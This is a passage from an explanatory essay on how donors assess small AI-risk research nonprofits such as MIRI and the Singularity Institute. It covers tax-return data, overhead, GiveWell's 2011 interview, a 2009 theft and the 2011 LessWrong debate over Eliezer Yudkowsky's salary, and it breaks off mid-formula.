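# How donors judge AI-risk research nonprofits, and the argument over paying staff salaries

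## What a donor can learn about a small AI-risk nonprofit

Existential risk from artificial intelligence is the possibility that future AI systems will kill everyone or permanently end human control of the future. Several small nonprofits study this risk and how to prevent it, and most of them depend on donations. The one with the longest public record is the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), which began in 2000 as the Singularity Institute and took its present name in 2013. Its staff have worked on the mathematics of making a very capable AI system reliably pursue a chosen goal, run workshops to recruit programmers and mathematicians, and, more recently, written policy papers on how governments could control AI development.

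Many of the people who give to small AI-risk nonprofits, or argue about giving to them, come from a few overlapping communities. Members of the effective altruism (EA) movement try to find and fund whatever does the most good, and their main public discussion site is the EA Forum. LessWrong is an online forum about reasoning and AI, set up in 2009 by Eliezer Yudkowsky, a co-founder of the Singularity Institute. Its members later argued in public over the Institute's 2009 accounts. Holden Karnofsky and Elie Hassenfeld founded GiveWell in 2007 to evaluate charities, mostly in global health, and it publishes its evidence alongside its recommendations.

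Donors to AI-risk nonprofits lack the kind of evidence GiveWell usually works with. A charity that hands out bed nets against malaria does the same thing over and over. Its staff can count the nets, surveyors can check whether families sleep under them, and randomised trials have measured how far nets reduce child deaths. Combined with the charity's costs, these figures give a rough estimate of the cost of saving a life. The estimate may be off by a lot, but a donor who doubts it can identify which figure to dispute.

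MIRI has no such repeated activity. Its researchers try to answer a question once, and nobody can work out a success rate from a single attempt. In its appeal to donors for 2020, MIRI (2019) warned that years can pass between sizeable results in this kind of research. Nate Soares, then the executive director, wrote in the same appeal that progress had been slower than expected, though he felt steadily less confused from week to week. A researcher could sincerely write that whether or not he was on the way to a breakthrough. The final test is whether advanced AI turns out well for humanity, and it will come once, if at all, perhaps decades after the gift.

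Secrecy made MIRI's research even harder for donors to judge. MIRI was asking the public for $1 million towards research that most donors could not read. Its researchers worked at the time under what the organisation called nondisclosure by default, and most of their work was not public. One argument for keeping such work private is that an insight into how to build safe AI may also help somebody build unsafe AI.

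### The yearly return

Donors can read a charity's tax return. Most US charities with at least $200,000 in yearly receipts or $500,000 in assets must file Form 990 with the Internal Revenue Service (IRS) every year. The IRS's *Instructions for Form 990 Return of Organization Exempt From Income Tax* (2025) sets these thresholds and requires charities to keep each return open to the public for three years. The IRS also warns filers that some readers will have no other source of information about the charity.

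MIRI's *Form 990* (2025), which covers the calendar year 2024, gives an idea of what such a reader gets:

| MIRI in 2024 | US dollars |
| --- | --- |
| Revenue | 1,534,913 |
| – of which gifts and grants | 595,907 |
| – of which investment income | 894,015 |
| Spending | 6,508,701 |
| – of which pay and benefits | 4,895,175 |
| Deficit | 4,973,788 |
| Net assets at the end of the year | 15,242,215 |

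A donor who reads only one year's tax return will probably misjudge a nonprofit like MIRI, in one direction or the other, because its income varies so much. In 2024 it ran a deficit of almost $5 million on revenue of $1.5 million, which would be alarming for a charity with steady income. But MIRI's yearly contributions ranged from about $0.6 million to $7.6 million between 2020 and 2024, excluding gifts that count as "unusual grants" under the tax rules. It was spending money from earlier years, and what remained at the end of 2024 would have covered a little over two more years at the same rate, though donors had restricted the use of at least $6.2 million of it.

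The return also lists the pay of every officer and director, whatever they earn. It must include key employees, meaning people with more than $150,000 in pay and real influence over the organisation, and the five best-paid remaining staff who earned more than $100,000. The pay shown is reported compensation, which comes from the wage form for the calendar year and can differ from the agreed yearly salary. A charity that discovers a significant theft or embezzlement must also report what happened and how much was taken, though it should not name the culprit.

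A nonprofit's tax return leaves out much of what a donor would most like to know. The IRS tells charities to describe their achievements in numbers where they can, such as clients served or days of care, but it lets research organisations describe their aims instead. On its return, MIRI listed the titles of three papers on AI governance and three media outlets on which its staff had appeared. A donor can look up the papers, but the return doesn't show whether they were any good or whether any government took notice.

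Most donors' names are also missing from the public return. Under the IRS's *Instructions for Schedule B (Form 990)* (2024), charities must report the names of large contributors to the IRS but may withhold them from the public copy. MIRI voluntarily names some of its donors. A late-2024 version of its web page *Transparency and Financials* listed ten contributors of at least $500,000 each, two of them anonymous cryptocurrency investors, out of 4,488 donors since the founding. One of the ten, Edwin Evans, is also a board member. Large donors often sit on charity boards, and there is nothing improper in that, but someone reading only the public return could not have spotted the connection.

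The compensation table in MIRI's return for 2024 lists 15 people, including board members, so it leaves out at least 13 of the organization's 28 employees. The information is also old by the time donors can see it. MIRI signed that return in November 2025, so a donor deciding in the autumn of 2025 was working from the accounts for 2023.

### Conflicts of interest

A conflict of interest is a personal, financial or professional tie that could bias someone who gives, recommends or spends money. On Form 990, a charity answers yes or no to whether it has a written policy on such conflicts. Donors can easily read too much into a "yes", because the IRS's definition for this question covers only cases in which a person in authority could benefit financially from a decision, directly or through family or a business. It expressly excludes someone who sits on the boards of two charities and has duties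 to both, if that person has no money at stake.

Universities often define conflicts of interest more broadly. MIT's *Financial Conflicts of Interest in Research Policy* (2025) includes any situation where "financial or other personal considerations" could compromise a researcher's judgement. The difference matters in AI-risk research because the field is small, so a grant adviser may be a friend or former colleague of the applicants. The narrower definition would not count that as a conflict.

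MIRI publishes its *Conflict of Interest Policy* on its website. The policy applies to directors, officers and any employee who can influence the organisation's actions. It lists donors, "affinity organizations", family members and friends among the parties with whom a conflict may arise, but its examples of how one arises are mostly about money or position, such as owning shares, holding office, or receiving fees or gifts. Friendship alone is not among them, although the policy says its lists are incomplete. When a conflict exists, a transaction can go ahead only if the person discloses the interest and stays out of the approval, there is a competitive bid or comparable valuation, and the board finds the deal to be in MIRI's interest. The posted text still has a template's brackets where it names the board or a committee as the decision-maker. In practice the decision fell to the board,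 because MIRI reported having no committees with the power to act on the board's behalf.

MIRI reported that its board reviewed industry salary data, discussed and voted on the pay of officers and directors, and excluded members with a conflict of interest from both the discussion and the vote. Three of the five voting members counted as independent. This is roughly the procedure the IRS looks for, and it gives a donor some assurance that nobody sets their own salary. It gives no assurance about conflicts of interest among funders or advisers who recommend grants to the charity, because a charity's policy binds only its own people.

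### Institutes inside larger bodies

MIRI's finances have drawn more public argument than most, partly because more of them are public. The Center for Human-Compatible AI (CHAI) works on similar problems inside the University of California, Berkeley. CHAI's *Donate* page directs donors to make cheques out to the UC Berkeley Foundation. Good Ventures' *UC Berkeley — Center for Human-Compatible Artificial Intelligence (2021)* records a grant of $11,955,246 over five years to the university, which the large funder Open Philanthropy had recommended. The centre has no tax return of its own, and state institutions are generally exempt from filing one.

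A donor to an AI-safety institute at a private university would learn little more. The university files a Form 990, but it covers the whole institution. In an IRS example, the dean of a law school that brings in more than a tenth of the university's revenue meets the test for having their pay listed, and the head of a small department does not. The director of an AI-safety institute with a dozen staff normally wouldn't meet it either.

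A young nonprofit's finances can be just as hard to find. FAR.AI's *We are committed to transparency* explains that this AI-safety research group spent most of 2022 as a project of another charity, the Players Philanthropy Fund, whose return covers the group's finances for that period. An organisation that publishes a full set of returns, as MIRI does back to 2000, therefore faces questions that others don't. Donors who judge organisations by how many awkward figures they find will tend to mark down the open ones.

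### Overhead, and why it says little here

Overhead is spending on administration and fundraising rather than on a charity's programmes. Donors have long used it as a quick test of thrift, and they can easily work it out from Form 990, where charities must divide their costs into programme services, management and general, and fundraising. In 2024 MIRI reported $5,007,867 for programme services, $1,478,404 for management and general, and $22,430 for fundraising, so its overhead was about 23% of spending.

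A salary can go in any of the columns, depending on the work the person does. A chief executive's pay normally goes under management, except for time spent directly supervising programmes or raising money. If an employee spends 40% of their time on fundraising and 60% on managing a programme, the IRS says the charity must split their salary in the same proportions. A researcher at a research charity is carrying out the programme, so their entire salary is programme spending.

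This makes overhead nearly useless for judging whether staff are overpaid, which is what donors to these organisations tend to ask about. If MIRI had paid its researchers an extra $1 million in total in 2024 for the same work, its overhead would have fallen from 23% to 20%. A very low figure could mean a lean office, generous research salaries, or researchers who do their own bookkeeping.

### What the money buys

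MIRI planned to spend most of its 2020 budget on staff. It projected spending between $6.4 million and $7.4 million, with a best guess of $6.8 million. It allotted about $3.56 million to research personnel, $1.4 million to general personnel, $0.51 million to new research staff and $0.8 million to the cost of doing business, just over half of it rent.

The first three items, which cover spending on people, add up to $5.47 million. That is 80% of the $6.8 million best guess and 87% of the $6.27 million total for all four items. Not all of it is salary in the strict sense, because the figure for research personnel includes interns and contractors. Still, the 80% share is consistent with the return for 2024, in which pay and benefits took 75% of spending.

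Dividing $5.47 million by the 30 people MIRI then employed overstates the cost per person, at about $182,000, because the total includes interns, contractors and people MIRI had yet to hire. Excluding the new research staff and an estimated $0.56 million for interns and contractors leaves $4.4 million for 31 people (the 30, plus one planned hire in operations), or about $142,000 each. MIRI's chief operating officer accepted this estimate as reasonable. It is an average cost to the employer, and a given person's salary could be well above or below it.

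Growth also meant hiring more people. In its *MIRI 2017 Fundraiser and Strategy Update* (2017), MIRI said the amount of extra money it could use rose roughly linearly with the number of researchers it added, and guessed that it would spend $3.5 million in 2019. A year later, MIRI (2018) tested its new forecast for 2019 and found that the overwhelming majority of the uncertainty came from how many research staff it would hire. It hired quickly and spent around $6 million in 2019.

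AI-risk research has almost no expenses besides salaries, so asking whether donations should pay salaries is close to asking whether the organisation should be funded, and at what price. Earmarking a gift for rent doesn't avoid funding salaries, since it frees the same amount of other money for pay. A donor who objects to salaries as such has in effect decided against funding this kind of research.

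A donor can want the organisation to exist and still reasonably disagree with how much it pays its staff. At an average of $142,000 per person, the $1 million that MIRI hoped to raise at the end of 2019 would pay for about seven people for a year. If average pay were a fifth lower, it would pay for almost nine. Whether that is a better deal depends on whether the same people would still take the job and, if not, how much worse the work would be, and Form 990 doesn't include either piece of information.

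## The Singularity Institute's accounts are read in public, 2000–2011

By 2010 the Singularity Institute was ten years old, and readers of GiveWell's blog had asked Karnofsky several times whether it was worth giving to. Karnofsky (2016) recalled hearing about Yudkowsky's views in 2007 from people in the circle that became effective altruism. He first answered the readers' question publicly in GiveWell's *Singularity Summit* (2010), a short post named after the Institute's yearly conference, which he planned to attend. He thought that AI carried enormous risks and benefits and that people were wrong to laugh the subject off, but he didn't think the Institute was a strong opportunity for a donor to do good.

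### Doubts about accountability

Karnofsky was already wary of small charities in May 2009, when he argued in GiveWell's post *Small, unproven charities* that the worst outcome for someone who funds a new charity is that it succeeds financially but fails at its work. Its donors grow attached to it and stop asking whether it achieves anything, and it can carry on for decades, using money and people that could have saved lives elsewhere. He thought donors should expect this by default and give only if they knew the field, had looked at similar past projects, trusted the people in charge, and believed the charity would be able to prove its success or else notice its failure and close.

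Critics of the Institute quoted this argument on LessWrong in 2010. Few casual donors could have met its conditions in the Institute's case, because there were hardly any similar projects to look at and no early test of success.

The most persistent critic, who signed his comments on GiveWell's blog as Jonah S., posted a series of criticisms on LessWrong that August. He agreed that reducing existential risk ultimately mattered more than aid to poor countries. But he thought the Institute wasn't transparent or accountable enough, and that donors should assume the worst about any such charity. He advised them to put the money into a donor-advised fund, an account from which a donor can make grants later, and wait for a more open organisation to appear. He also asked the Institute to publish a page about its own mistakes, as GiveWell did. In 2014 he added a note that his criticisms no longer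 applied to MIRI.

Commenters on GiveWell's 2010 post argued over how much evidence a donor needs when the stakes are this high. One reader suggested that if a charity could reduce the risk of human extinction even slightly, no charity that helps people alive today could match it. Karnofsky accepted this as literally stated, but none of the many proposals he had discussed for reducing existential risk directly had convinced him that it would help more than negligibly. It bothered him that the arguments for such charities would sound equally good whatever their plans and whoever their staff. He thought projects with tangible results in the short or medium term were more accountable, because their founders could find out if they were wrong.

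The philosopher Nick Beckstead replied with an analogy to voting. A voter in a swing state may have a 1 in 10 million chance of deciding a presidential election, but that doesn't make voting irrational. By the same reasoning, a donor could sensibly pay for a 1 in 10 million chance of cutting existential risk by one percentage point. That is an average reduction of one in a billion, which Beckstead thought a lifetime of effective donations could plausibly achieve.

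Karnofsky answered that he didn't object to small probabilities in themselves, and would pay to avert a one-in-a-billion chance of a billion deaths if he were confident in the figure. But his only basis for putting the Institute's chance of success above any threshold was that his brain couldn't assign a low enough number to a vague story. Giving on that basis seemed to him like falling for Pascal's mugging, a thought experiment in which a stranger asks for money and promises a reward so large that even a tiny chance of it seems to justify paying. Beckstead thought a person could be confident that a probability was at least, say, one in a million without knowing its exact value. That is true of many things, but a donor needs a reason to set the minimum there, and Karnofsky hadn't found one for the Institute's own work.

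### GiveWell's interview, February 2011

Karnofsky visited the Institute in February 2011 and interviewed Jasen Murray, who ran its visiting fellows programme, and others. Karnofsky's notes give rough figures for the Institute's costs. Yudkowsky earned about $80,000 a year, the president Michael Vassar $60,000, the chief operating officer Amy Willey $50,000, and the researcher Anna Salamon $36,000. The visiting fellows received room and board, and a few of them got another $1,500 a month. The fellows programme cost about $15,000 a month in all.

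The Institute estimated its total costs at around $500,000 a year. The four salaries come to $226,000, and the fellows' programme would add $180,000 if it ran all year. Together they make up about 80% of the total, roughly the share that MIRI planned to spend on people in 2020. The Institute's income over the previous year had been between $500,000 and $700,000. The investor Peter Thiel gave $250,000 of that, between a little over a third and half of the total.

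Karnofsky then asked whether the Institute could do substantially more with substantially more money. Its representatives answered that they had no immediate plans for more funding. Vassar wanted to start a panel of scientists to make sense of confusing research on subjects such as nutrition, and the Institute was considering better premises. A project to build a safe AI might one day cost several million dollars a year, but the groundwork and the team for it didn't exist yet. Karnofsky concluded that the Institute wasn't asking GiveWell to recommend it to new donors. The remaining question was whether existing donors should keep giving.

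He accepted many of the Institute's more controversial premises, including the claim that unsafe AI could be an existential risk, but he doubted that it had the right team or approach. Many impressive people had a loose connection with it, such as speaking at its conference, but few endorsed its ability to carry out its mission. He wanted to see patents, commercially viable inventions, or publications outside philosophy. He didn't think the mission required any of these, but he thought people with rare insight should be able to turn it into something outsiders could recognise.

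The Institute's representatives agreed with part of this and said they were already trying to publish in academic journals. They blamed the thin record partly on changes of direction. Yudkowsky had begun a new programming language, Flare, and dropped it when he decided that it solved the wrong problem. They were less sure about patents and products, which might help somebody build an unsafe AI. Karnofsky suggested speech recognition or translation software as harmless alternatives. If the Institute was right about the danger, a donor could learn little about the quality of its staff from its lack of products, but if Karnofsky was right, the Institute had ruled out one of the few tests it could have taken.

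Besides Thiel, the Institute's representatives named as an endorser Jaan Tallinn, a co-founder of Skype, who had spent several days around San Francisco looking for a good rebuttal of the Institute's ideas and had found none. Karnofsky said that talking to Tallinn might change his own mind, and phoned him on 10 May. In their edited notes of the call, Karnofsky and Tallinn (2011) record that Tallinn knew little about the Institute's research output. He thought the Institute's most important contribution by far was having pointed out the problem of making AI safe. That is a good reason to be grateful to the Institute, and possibly to fund it, but it is weak evidence about its research.

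Some of the Institute's supporters thought the interview was unfair. Louie Helm, who later became its director of development, objected that Murray ran a summer programme for students and wouldn't have known about funding needs. Karnofsky replied that Vassar had arranged the meeting with Murray, and that he had included corrections from both Vassar and Willey. The notes are therefore a fair record of what the Institute would let him publish, though they may not show everything its board had in mind. In a January 2012 comment on GiveWell's blog, Karnofsky added that the Institute's representatives had since implied that they could use more money, but had shown no interest in explaining how.

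### Brandon Reinhart reads the tax returns

Karnofsky had relied on what the Institute told him about its finances. Two months later Brandon Reinhart, a LessWrong member, looked them up. On 24 April 2011 the pseudonymous writer Gwern had posted an amateur analysis of the Girl Scouts' accounts and suggested that somebody examine the Institute's in the same way. Reinhart posted a first draft, *SIAI Fundraising* (2011), the next day and asked readers to find his mistakes. They found several, including that he had counted part of Yudkowsky's pay twice. He published the corrected version, *SIAI—An Examination* (2011), about a week later.

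Reinhart had never worked through a charity's tax documents before. He had no affiliation with the Institute and had never given it money, but he had already pledged to pay for someone to attend a rationality camp it was running. He disclosed this at the top and warned readers that the research had persuaded him that donating was valuable, and that he couldn't keep this belief out of his writing.

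He downloaded eight yearly returns, for 2002 to 2009, and copied the figures into a spreadsheet. Four were on Form 990-EZ, a shorter version of Form 990 for smaller charities. He had no data for 2000 or 2001. For each year he checked whether the closing balance followed from the opening balance, income and spending, and whether the next return opened with that closing balance.

The returns contained two discrepancies. The 2004 return closed with $32,445.76, where Reinhart expected $32,450.41. He called this a typo of $4.86 (the figures actually differ by $4.65), and the next return opened with the correct amount. The Institute also began 2006 with $70,179 less than its 2005 figures implied. It had estimated its 2005 programme spending at $72,000, so Reinhart concluded that its 2005 totals left out most of that spending. Later returns were consistent with this, and he was satisfied that no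 money was missing. He was probably right, but the two amounts don't match exactly, and only the Institute's own books could settle the question.

### The theft

In its 2009 return, the Institute reported that $118,803 had been stolen that year. This was about 19% of the $631,794 in gross receipts that Willey had reported to GiveWell for 2009, and more than Willey and Vassar earned together. The theft doesn't come up in Karnofsky's notes of the February interview. Reinhart explained in two sentences that it had lowered the year-end balance and that the Institute was pursuing legal restitution.

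Readers supplied some of the details in the comments on *SIAI Fundraising*. Vassar had told supporters in a December 2009 email that the Institute had trusted someone who took advantage of it, and that the legal action limited what he could disclose. Police arrested a contractor the same month. An early crime report listed a loss of $51,000, so the Institute presumably discovered the rest afterwards. When people asked about the criminal case, it was still open and the Institute hadn't recovered most of the money.

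A commenter on Reinhart's final version explained what had changed. Board members could now look at the bank accounts online at any time, and they reviewed the transactions at their monthly meetings. The board was largely new, and three of its five members were major recent donors. The Institute had pressed criminal charges instead of suing, to deter others. These measures were sensible, but donors learned about them from an internet comment, and only because somebody had asked. Another reader pointed out that a failure of internal controls is evidence of more to come, and in 2012 Karnofsky counted the theft against the Institute's management.

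### What Reinhart got wrong beforehand

Reinhart had some guesses about the Institute before he opened the returns, and he reported how they turned out:

| Reinhart's guess | What he found |
| --- | --- |
| The Institute was losing money | It ran a surplus every year except 2008 |
| The Singularity Summit was losing money | Fees and sponsorship kept up with its costs |
| Yudkowsky earned about $70,000 | The 2009 return listed $95,550, a figure that a payroll error had inflated |
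| Most of the money came from many small donors | A few large donors supplied most of it |

The payroll error makes the guess about Yudkowsky's pay look less accurate than it was, and the figure soon led to a separate argument. The guess about donors was much further off. In 2007 Thiel gave $125,000 and two other people gave $123,000 and $75,000, for a total of $323,000. Reinhart could see such gifts because the Institute's 2009 return itemized them for several earlier years. He wrote in his draft that the Institute would have to cut its services if it lost any major donor. He suggested that LessWrong members apply for grants on its behalf, write software and donate the revenue, or compete for prizes.

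The conference surprised Reinhart most. The Institute had started it in 2006 and kept it free until 2008, when it began charging for registration and taking sponsorship. Reinhart reported that it made a surplus in 2010. The 2010 return wasn't out yet, so he can't have got this from the returns, but the Institute had also told Karnofsky that the conference was slightly profitable. If so, it publicized the Institute without taking money from its other work.

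Reinhart judged the Institute's finances sound and its spending highly efficient. He decided to donate more than he had pledged, but had not yet agreed on an amount with his wife.

### What the returns could not show

The case that the Institute's finances were sound is fairly good. Apart from the theft and a reserve too small to cover a year's spending, little in the eight returns should have alarmed a donor. The case that it was efficient is much weaker. Reinhart was impressed that officers' total pay had fallen for several years while the Institute took on more activities, but his draft contained a note that the graph of officers' pay still had to account for how long each officer had served. The total may have fallen simply because there were fewer officers, or because some left partway through a year.

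Efficiency also depends on results, and Reinhart had to look outside the accounts for those. "Tax documents can only tell us so much," he wrote. He thought 2009 had been cheaper than 2008 and also more productive, because the conference was bigger and the visiting fellows' programme had begun. He also reproduced a list of five papers and five talks the Institute had produced in 2009. Donors could see from the list that the staff had been busy, but Reinhart didn't try to assess whether any of this work made dangerous AI less likely.

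One of his readers would have preferred more analysis of whether the Institute's work was useful. Another proposed measuring the growth of LessWrong, media coverage and site traffic, all of which measure attention. In the comments on the draft, a donor asked what the Institute would do with extra money, for example, whether there was a particular researcher it wanted to hire but couldn't afford. The best available answer, from the GiveWell interview, was that there were no immediate plans. Someone linked to the interview in the comments on the final version, and one reader who followed the link became less hopeful about the Institute.

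Karnofsky and Reinhart examined the same organisation within a few months of each other and reached opposite conclusions, but they didn't contradict each other much because they asked different questions. Reinhart mostly checked whether the Institute had looked after its money. Karnofsky wanted to know whether its staff could achieve their goals and what another donation would change. Reinhart knew his work was incomplete, and proposed next asking GiveWell for advice, finding out what research was under way, and asking the Institute's staff what they would do immediately with more funds. He also wanted donors to have a way to verify the value of the core research in later years, but he didn't suggest one.

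He ended by asking the Institute to build up larger reserves, so that it could survive a bad year or hire a good researcher who happened to be available, and to itemise its programme costs in more detail than the law required. He also suggested moving somewhere cheaper, since researchers would probably have to accept less than market-rate pay. Under the draft, someone had already answered a half-joking proposal to move to Thailand, saying that staff needed to meet donors, board members and collaborators in the United States and that the flights would cancel out the savings. Finally, he asked for occasional news of what Yudkowsky and the other researchers were working on, because he thought donors would be more likely to keep giving if they knew.

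## The 2011 argument over Eliezer Yudkowsky's salary

After Reinhart posted his draft in April 2011, some readers thought the Institute had paid Yudkowsky about $180,000 in 2009. Its return for that year listed $95,550 for him under officers' pay. Elsewhere in the return, the Institute reported spending $83,934 on a programme, writing that Yudkowsky had finished the Sequences, a long series of posts on rationality, and was turning them into a book. Reinhart mistook this $83,934 for a payment to Yudkowsky on top of his salary.

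One past donor, commenting on *SIAI Fundraising*, called the salary the worst thing they had ever learned about the Institute. Another commenter suggested that giving the Institute a dollar meant giving 28 cents to someone who already earned $180,000. Somebody replied that this would be true only if the Institute divided new money in the same proportions as old money. That is a good objection, because if the salary stays the same, none of the next donation goes toward it.

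Yudkowsky then wrote that he had received his standard salary and nothing more, and that $84,000 sounded right for the year. Even $95,550 seemed too high to him. He recalled that the Institute's payroll company had counted his January 2010 pay in the 2009 tax year. One commenter had never donated, partly because they assumed that a small organisation with a large income must pay high salaries. After reading the correction, they gave $10 as a kind of restitution.

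The payroll explanation fits the numbers fairly well. A thirteenth month on a salary of $84,000 would bring the total to only $91,000, but thirteen equal payments adding up to $95,550 imply a yearly salary of $88,200. Reinhart's draft put the rise in Yudkowsky's pay between 2008 and 2009 at 7.8%, close to the 8.3% that an extra month on an unchanged salary would have added. GiveWell (2011) put his salary at about $80,000 in its interview notes from that February. His normal salary was therefore probably between $80,000 and $88,000.

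Reinhart expected the 2010 return to show a month less pay, which would have confirmed the error. ProPublica's *Machine Intelligence Research Institute Inc*, a page of data from the returns, gives only total officer pay for that year, $201,200. It lists Yudkowsky's pay separately starting in 2014, when it was $103,120.

### Comparisons with programmers

Reinhart thought it reasonable to compare Yudkowsky with professional software developers, and believed he could earn a fair amount more as one. If so, the Institute was paying him less than his market rate, and donors had little reason to object to his salary. Reinhart also expected the Institute to need first-rate programmers and academics, who would be expensive to recruit.

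Several readers doubted the comparison. One commenter on *SIAI* had seen no sign that Yudkowsky was an especially good programmer, and said the Institute was then looking for people with broad mathematical knowledge rather than programmers. The same commenter still thought $95,000 was probably reasonable, because donors wanted him to stay happy. Another asked what he would have earned if he had worked as a programmer for as long as the Institute had existed. Someone with experience of finance said that a bank or hedge fund would pay that much to anyone who could program and knew some mathematics. Others compared him with philosophers, writers, teachers and fundraisers, most of whom earn less than programmers, so whether the salary seemed reasonable depended largely on the profession chosen for comparison.

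One commenter proposed an experiment in which the Institute would employ Yudkowsky and Vassar half-time on half pay while they took ordinary jobs for the other half. Their outside pay would show roughly what their skills were worth, and they would have to produce results on short-term tasks. The commenter worried that the two men might be building comfortable careers at the Institute, perhaps without realising it, while achieving little. The commenter also thought that nonprofits should be as wary of depending on a single employee as companies are of depending on a single supplier.

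The replies were mostly hostile, and the best of them was that an ordinary job would measure the wrong thing. If a bored chief executive with a market salary in the millions replaced Yudkowsky at half his pay, the Institute could hardly tell its donors that it had made a huge stride towards safe AI. And if Yudkowsky turned out to be a mediocre software engineer, that wouldn't show his research was bad. The experiment would also take half his time away from the Institute, and he might resign over it.

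The proposer had a point, since nobody had checked whether Yudkowsky could get a programmer's salary. But even a firm job offer would only help establish the minimum the Institute had to pay to keep him. It could sensibly pay him anything from that amount up to what his work was worth to it. Donors wanted to know what his work was worth to the Institute, which software salaries couldn't show. As one commenter pointed out, an outside salary was relevant to the minimum only if Yudkowsky might really take the job. The commenter regarded quoting any other salary as a negotiating trick.

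### Enough to keep him working

Yudkowsky defended his pay without comparing it with anyone else's. He wrote that he was on the critical path for the Institute's mission, meaning that any delay to his work would delay the whole project, and that on a lower income he would have to spend time and energy on getting by. If all went well, he wrote, future civilisations would think it incredibly stupid to have saved money by paying him less. He said there was nothing more to it.

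This implies a stricter standard than market pay, under which the Institute should pay only what keeps him working well, however much he could earn elsewhere. Another commenter had already made a similar argument, saying that comforts, financial security and a sense of status might help keep him working well. But the commenter saw no sense in paying him more than $50,000 if the extra money made no difference to him.

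The rule is attractive for donors because it treats their money as scarce and doesn't depend on what anybody deserves, but it is very hard to check. One frugal reader tried. He took a quarter off $95,550 in compensation for benefits, leaving a salary of $71,662, and estimated that this came to about $50,000 after tax. He and his wife spent about $35,000 a year, and thought that higher rents where Yudkowsky lived accounted for the other $15,000. But the deduction for benefits was probably too large, because reported compensation leaves out most benefits, so Yudkowsky's take-home pay was probably higher than $50,000 even on his normal salary.

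The rule also means that two people can get different pay for similar work because their households differ. Vassar made about $52,000 in 2009, which one commenter thought was too little for New York or San Francisco. Another guessed that Vassar and Yudkowsky were both earning close to the minimum they could manage on, and that Vassar's minimum was lower, possibly because his household had other income. A reader who took the difference to be about marriage replied that paying people according to marital status was questionable and probably illegal. An employer that pays by the job avoids this problem but may pay some people more than they need.

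### What a founder should give up

Some time after the first comments, a LessWrong member called V_V accused Yudkowsky of not living by his own beliefs. Yudkowsky was asking other people to give up a substantial part of their income to save the world. V_V argued that he could do the same through salary sacrifice, accepting lower pay so that the Institute could hire more staff and do more research. V_V suggested that he might take a smaller house in a cheaper place, not that he live on a subsistence wage, since Yudkowsky claimed that his own survival was at stake. V_V expected him to say that a less comfortable life would make him less productive, and didn't believe it.

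The accusation drew on an answer in the *Transcription of Eliezer's January 2010 video Q&A*, where Yudkowsky says that people who faced the situation squarely couldn't justify trading any part of a future civilisation for something they could enjoy now. V_V had posted a shortened version of the answer, which another commenter called deceptively edited. V_V replied that the shortened version came from elsewhere and wasn't particularly misleading.

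Yudkowsky's full answer makes him look more consistent. Directly after the remark about future civilisation, he says that very few people can live like that and that he isn't one of them. He didn't expect it of donors either. He thought that somebody earning $500,000 on Wall Street and living on $50,000 would probably do better to spend $100,000 and donate $400,000, because more people would then follow the example. He admitted that even this was unrealistic, and said he was really asking high earners for a substantial fraction of their income. He was asking donors to give what they could sustain and applying roughly the same rule to himself. The $100,000 in his example was more than he had to live on.

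A weaker form of V_V's argument still holds, because a rule that lets people keep what they need leaves them to decide how much that is. When another reader asked how much Yudkowsky gave to charity, someone answered that his gift was the salary he didn't take. On this view, Yudkowsky could help most by working, so he should reduce his pay until any further cut would make him less effective. Yudkowsky said he did this. The reader replied that the interesting question was where that point was.

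The size of the gift also depends on what he could have earned elsewhere. If a software company would have paid him $120,000, he was giving up $36,000 a year, but if no employer would have paid him more than $84,000, he was giving up nothing, however hard he worked. The strongest reason for a donor to compare his salary with programmers' pay is to judge whether he is making a sacrifice like the one he asks of others. The comparison is of little use in deciding whether the Institute should pay the salary.

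### Whether to leave the Bay Area

Moving somewhere cheaper, as Reinhart had advised, could have cut salaries without lowering anyone's standard of living. V_V thought the Institute had little reason to be in Silicon Valley, because it didn't develop software, it produced mostly philosophical essays and papers, and few of its staff were computer scientists. It could still hold its yearly conference in California, and Thiel and the other large donors could fly in for meetings or hold them over the internet.

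One opponent pointed to the Wikimedia Foundation, the charity that runs Wikipedia. It moved from Florida to San Francisco in 2007 or 2008 to be nearer to recruits and large donors, and within a year or two it was receiving gifts and grants worth millions of dollars. The commenter had no obvious wish to defend the foundation, since he had disliked the expense of the move and had stopped donating because of how it used its money. But Wikipedia was already one of the best-known websites in the world, so the foundation might have raised the money anywhere.

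The same opponent argued that donors everywhere like to meet the people they fund in person, and suspected that Thiel would never have supported the Institute if it had stayed in Atlanta. GiveWell had also kept its office in New York, even after its staff had worked for a time in India, where living was much cheaper. V_V answered that Facebook had managed in Massachusetts until 2011. Facebook had actually moved to California in 2004, within months of its launch, so the example supports the opponent's argument.

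Staying was probably the safer choice. By the frugal reader's figures, a couple could have saved about $15,000 a year in rent by living somewhere cheaper. If, allowing for tax, the Institute could have cut each of its four salaries by $20,000 without making anyone worse off, it would have saved $80,000 a year. Thiel had given $250,000 the previous year. If the move had cost the Institute a third of that donation, it would have lost money, even before counting any recruits or other donors lost.

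Another reader suggested a compromise, in which someone whose job was networking would live in the Bay Area and the researchers would live elsewhere. This would have kept most of the contact with donors. Someone objected that colleagues work together less easily by email, and someone answered that they could use Skype. Nobody in the exchange had evidence about how much a small research group loses by working apart.

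### What donors may ask

The discussion of pay soon turned to Yudkowsky's private life. When a reader asked how he spent his disposable income, he replied that most of it went on housing and food in an expensive area, and that he spent roughly what he earned. A small donor then asked a more personal question about his household, acknowledging that it was rude. Yudkowsky said his salary was his to spend as he wished and he wasn't interested in having other people vote on it. He declined to answer more questions like it.

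He was entitled to refuse. The Institute paid him for his work, and employees don't owe their employer's funders an account of how they use their pay. The answer would also have been of little use to the donor in judging whether the donation was worthwhile. If his research was worth $84,000 a year to the Institute, it was worth that however he used the money.

Yudkowsky had defended his salary by need, saying that he couldn't work as well on less, which invited questions about how he spent it. If he had defended it as market pay, his household spending would have been irrelevant.

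The board can test a claim about need by talking to the employee in confidence, and donors can ask how the board did this. Donors can reasonably expect to know the salary, who approved it, what the board compared it with, whether the employee took part in the decision, and what work the money pays for. Reinhart found nothing in the return about how the Institute reviewed performance or adjusted salaries, which was a better reason for complaint than anything about Yudkowsky's spending.

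Three major outside donors held a majority on the board, alongside Vassar and Yudkowsky. One commenter found the Institute's dependence on a few donors reassuring, because they could stop giving if they thought Yudkowsky wasn't worth it. Another compared dismissing him to Nirvana firing its singer, Kurt Cobain, and thought that most of the money and attention would leave with him. If so, the board could hardly threaten to replace him, and the donors were in a weak bargaining position despite their majority.

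### How much a pay cut could cost

V_V and Yudkowsky disagreed about whether a pay cut would do more good than harm. Suppose that the Institute had reduced his salary by *C* dollars a year. The cut would have helped only if

*C* > *h* · *v* + *q* · *L*

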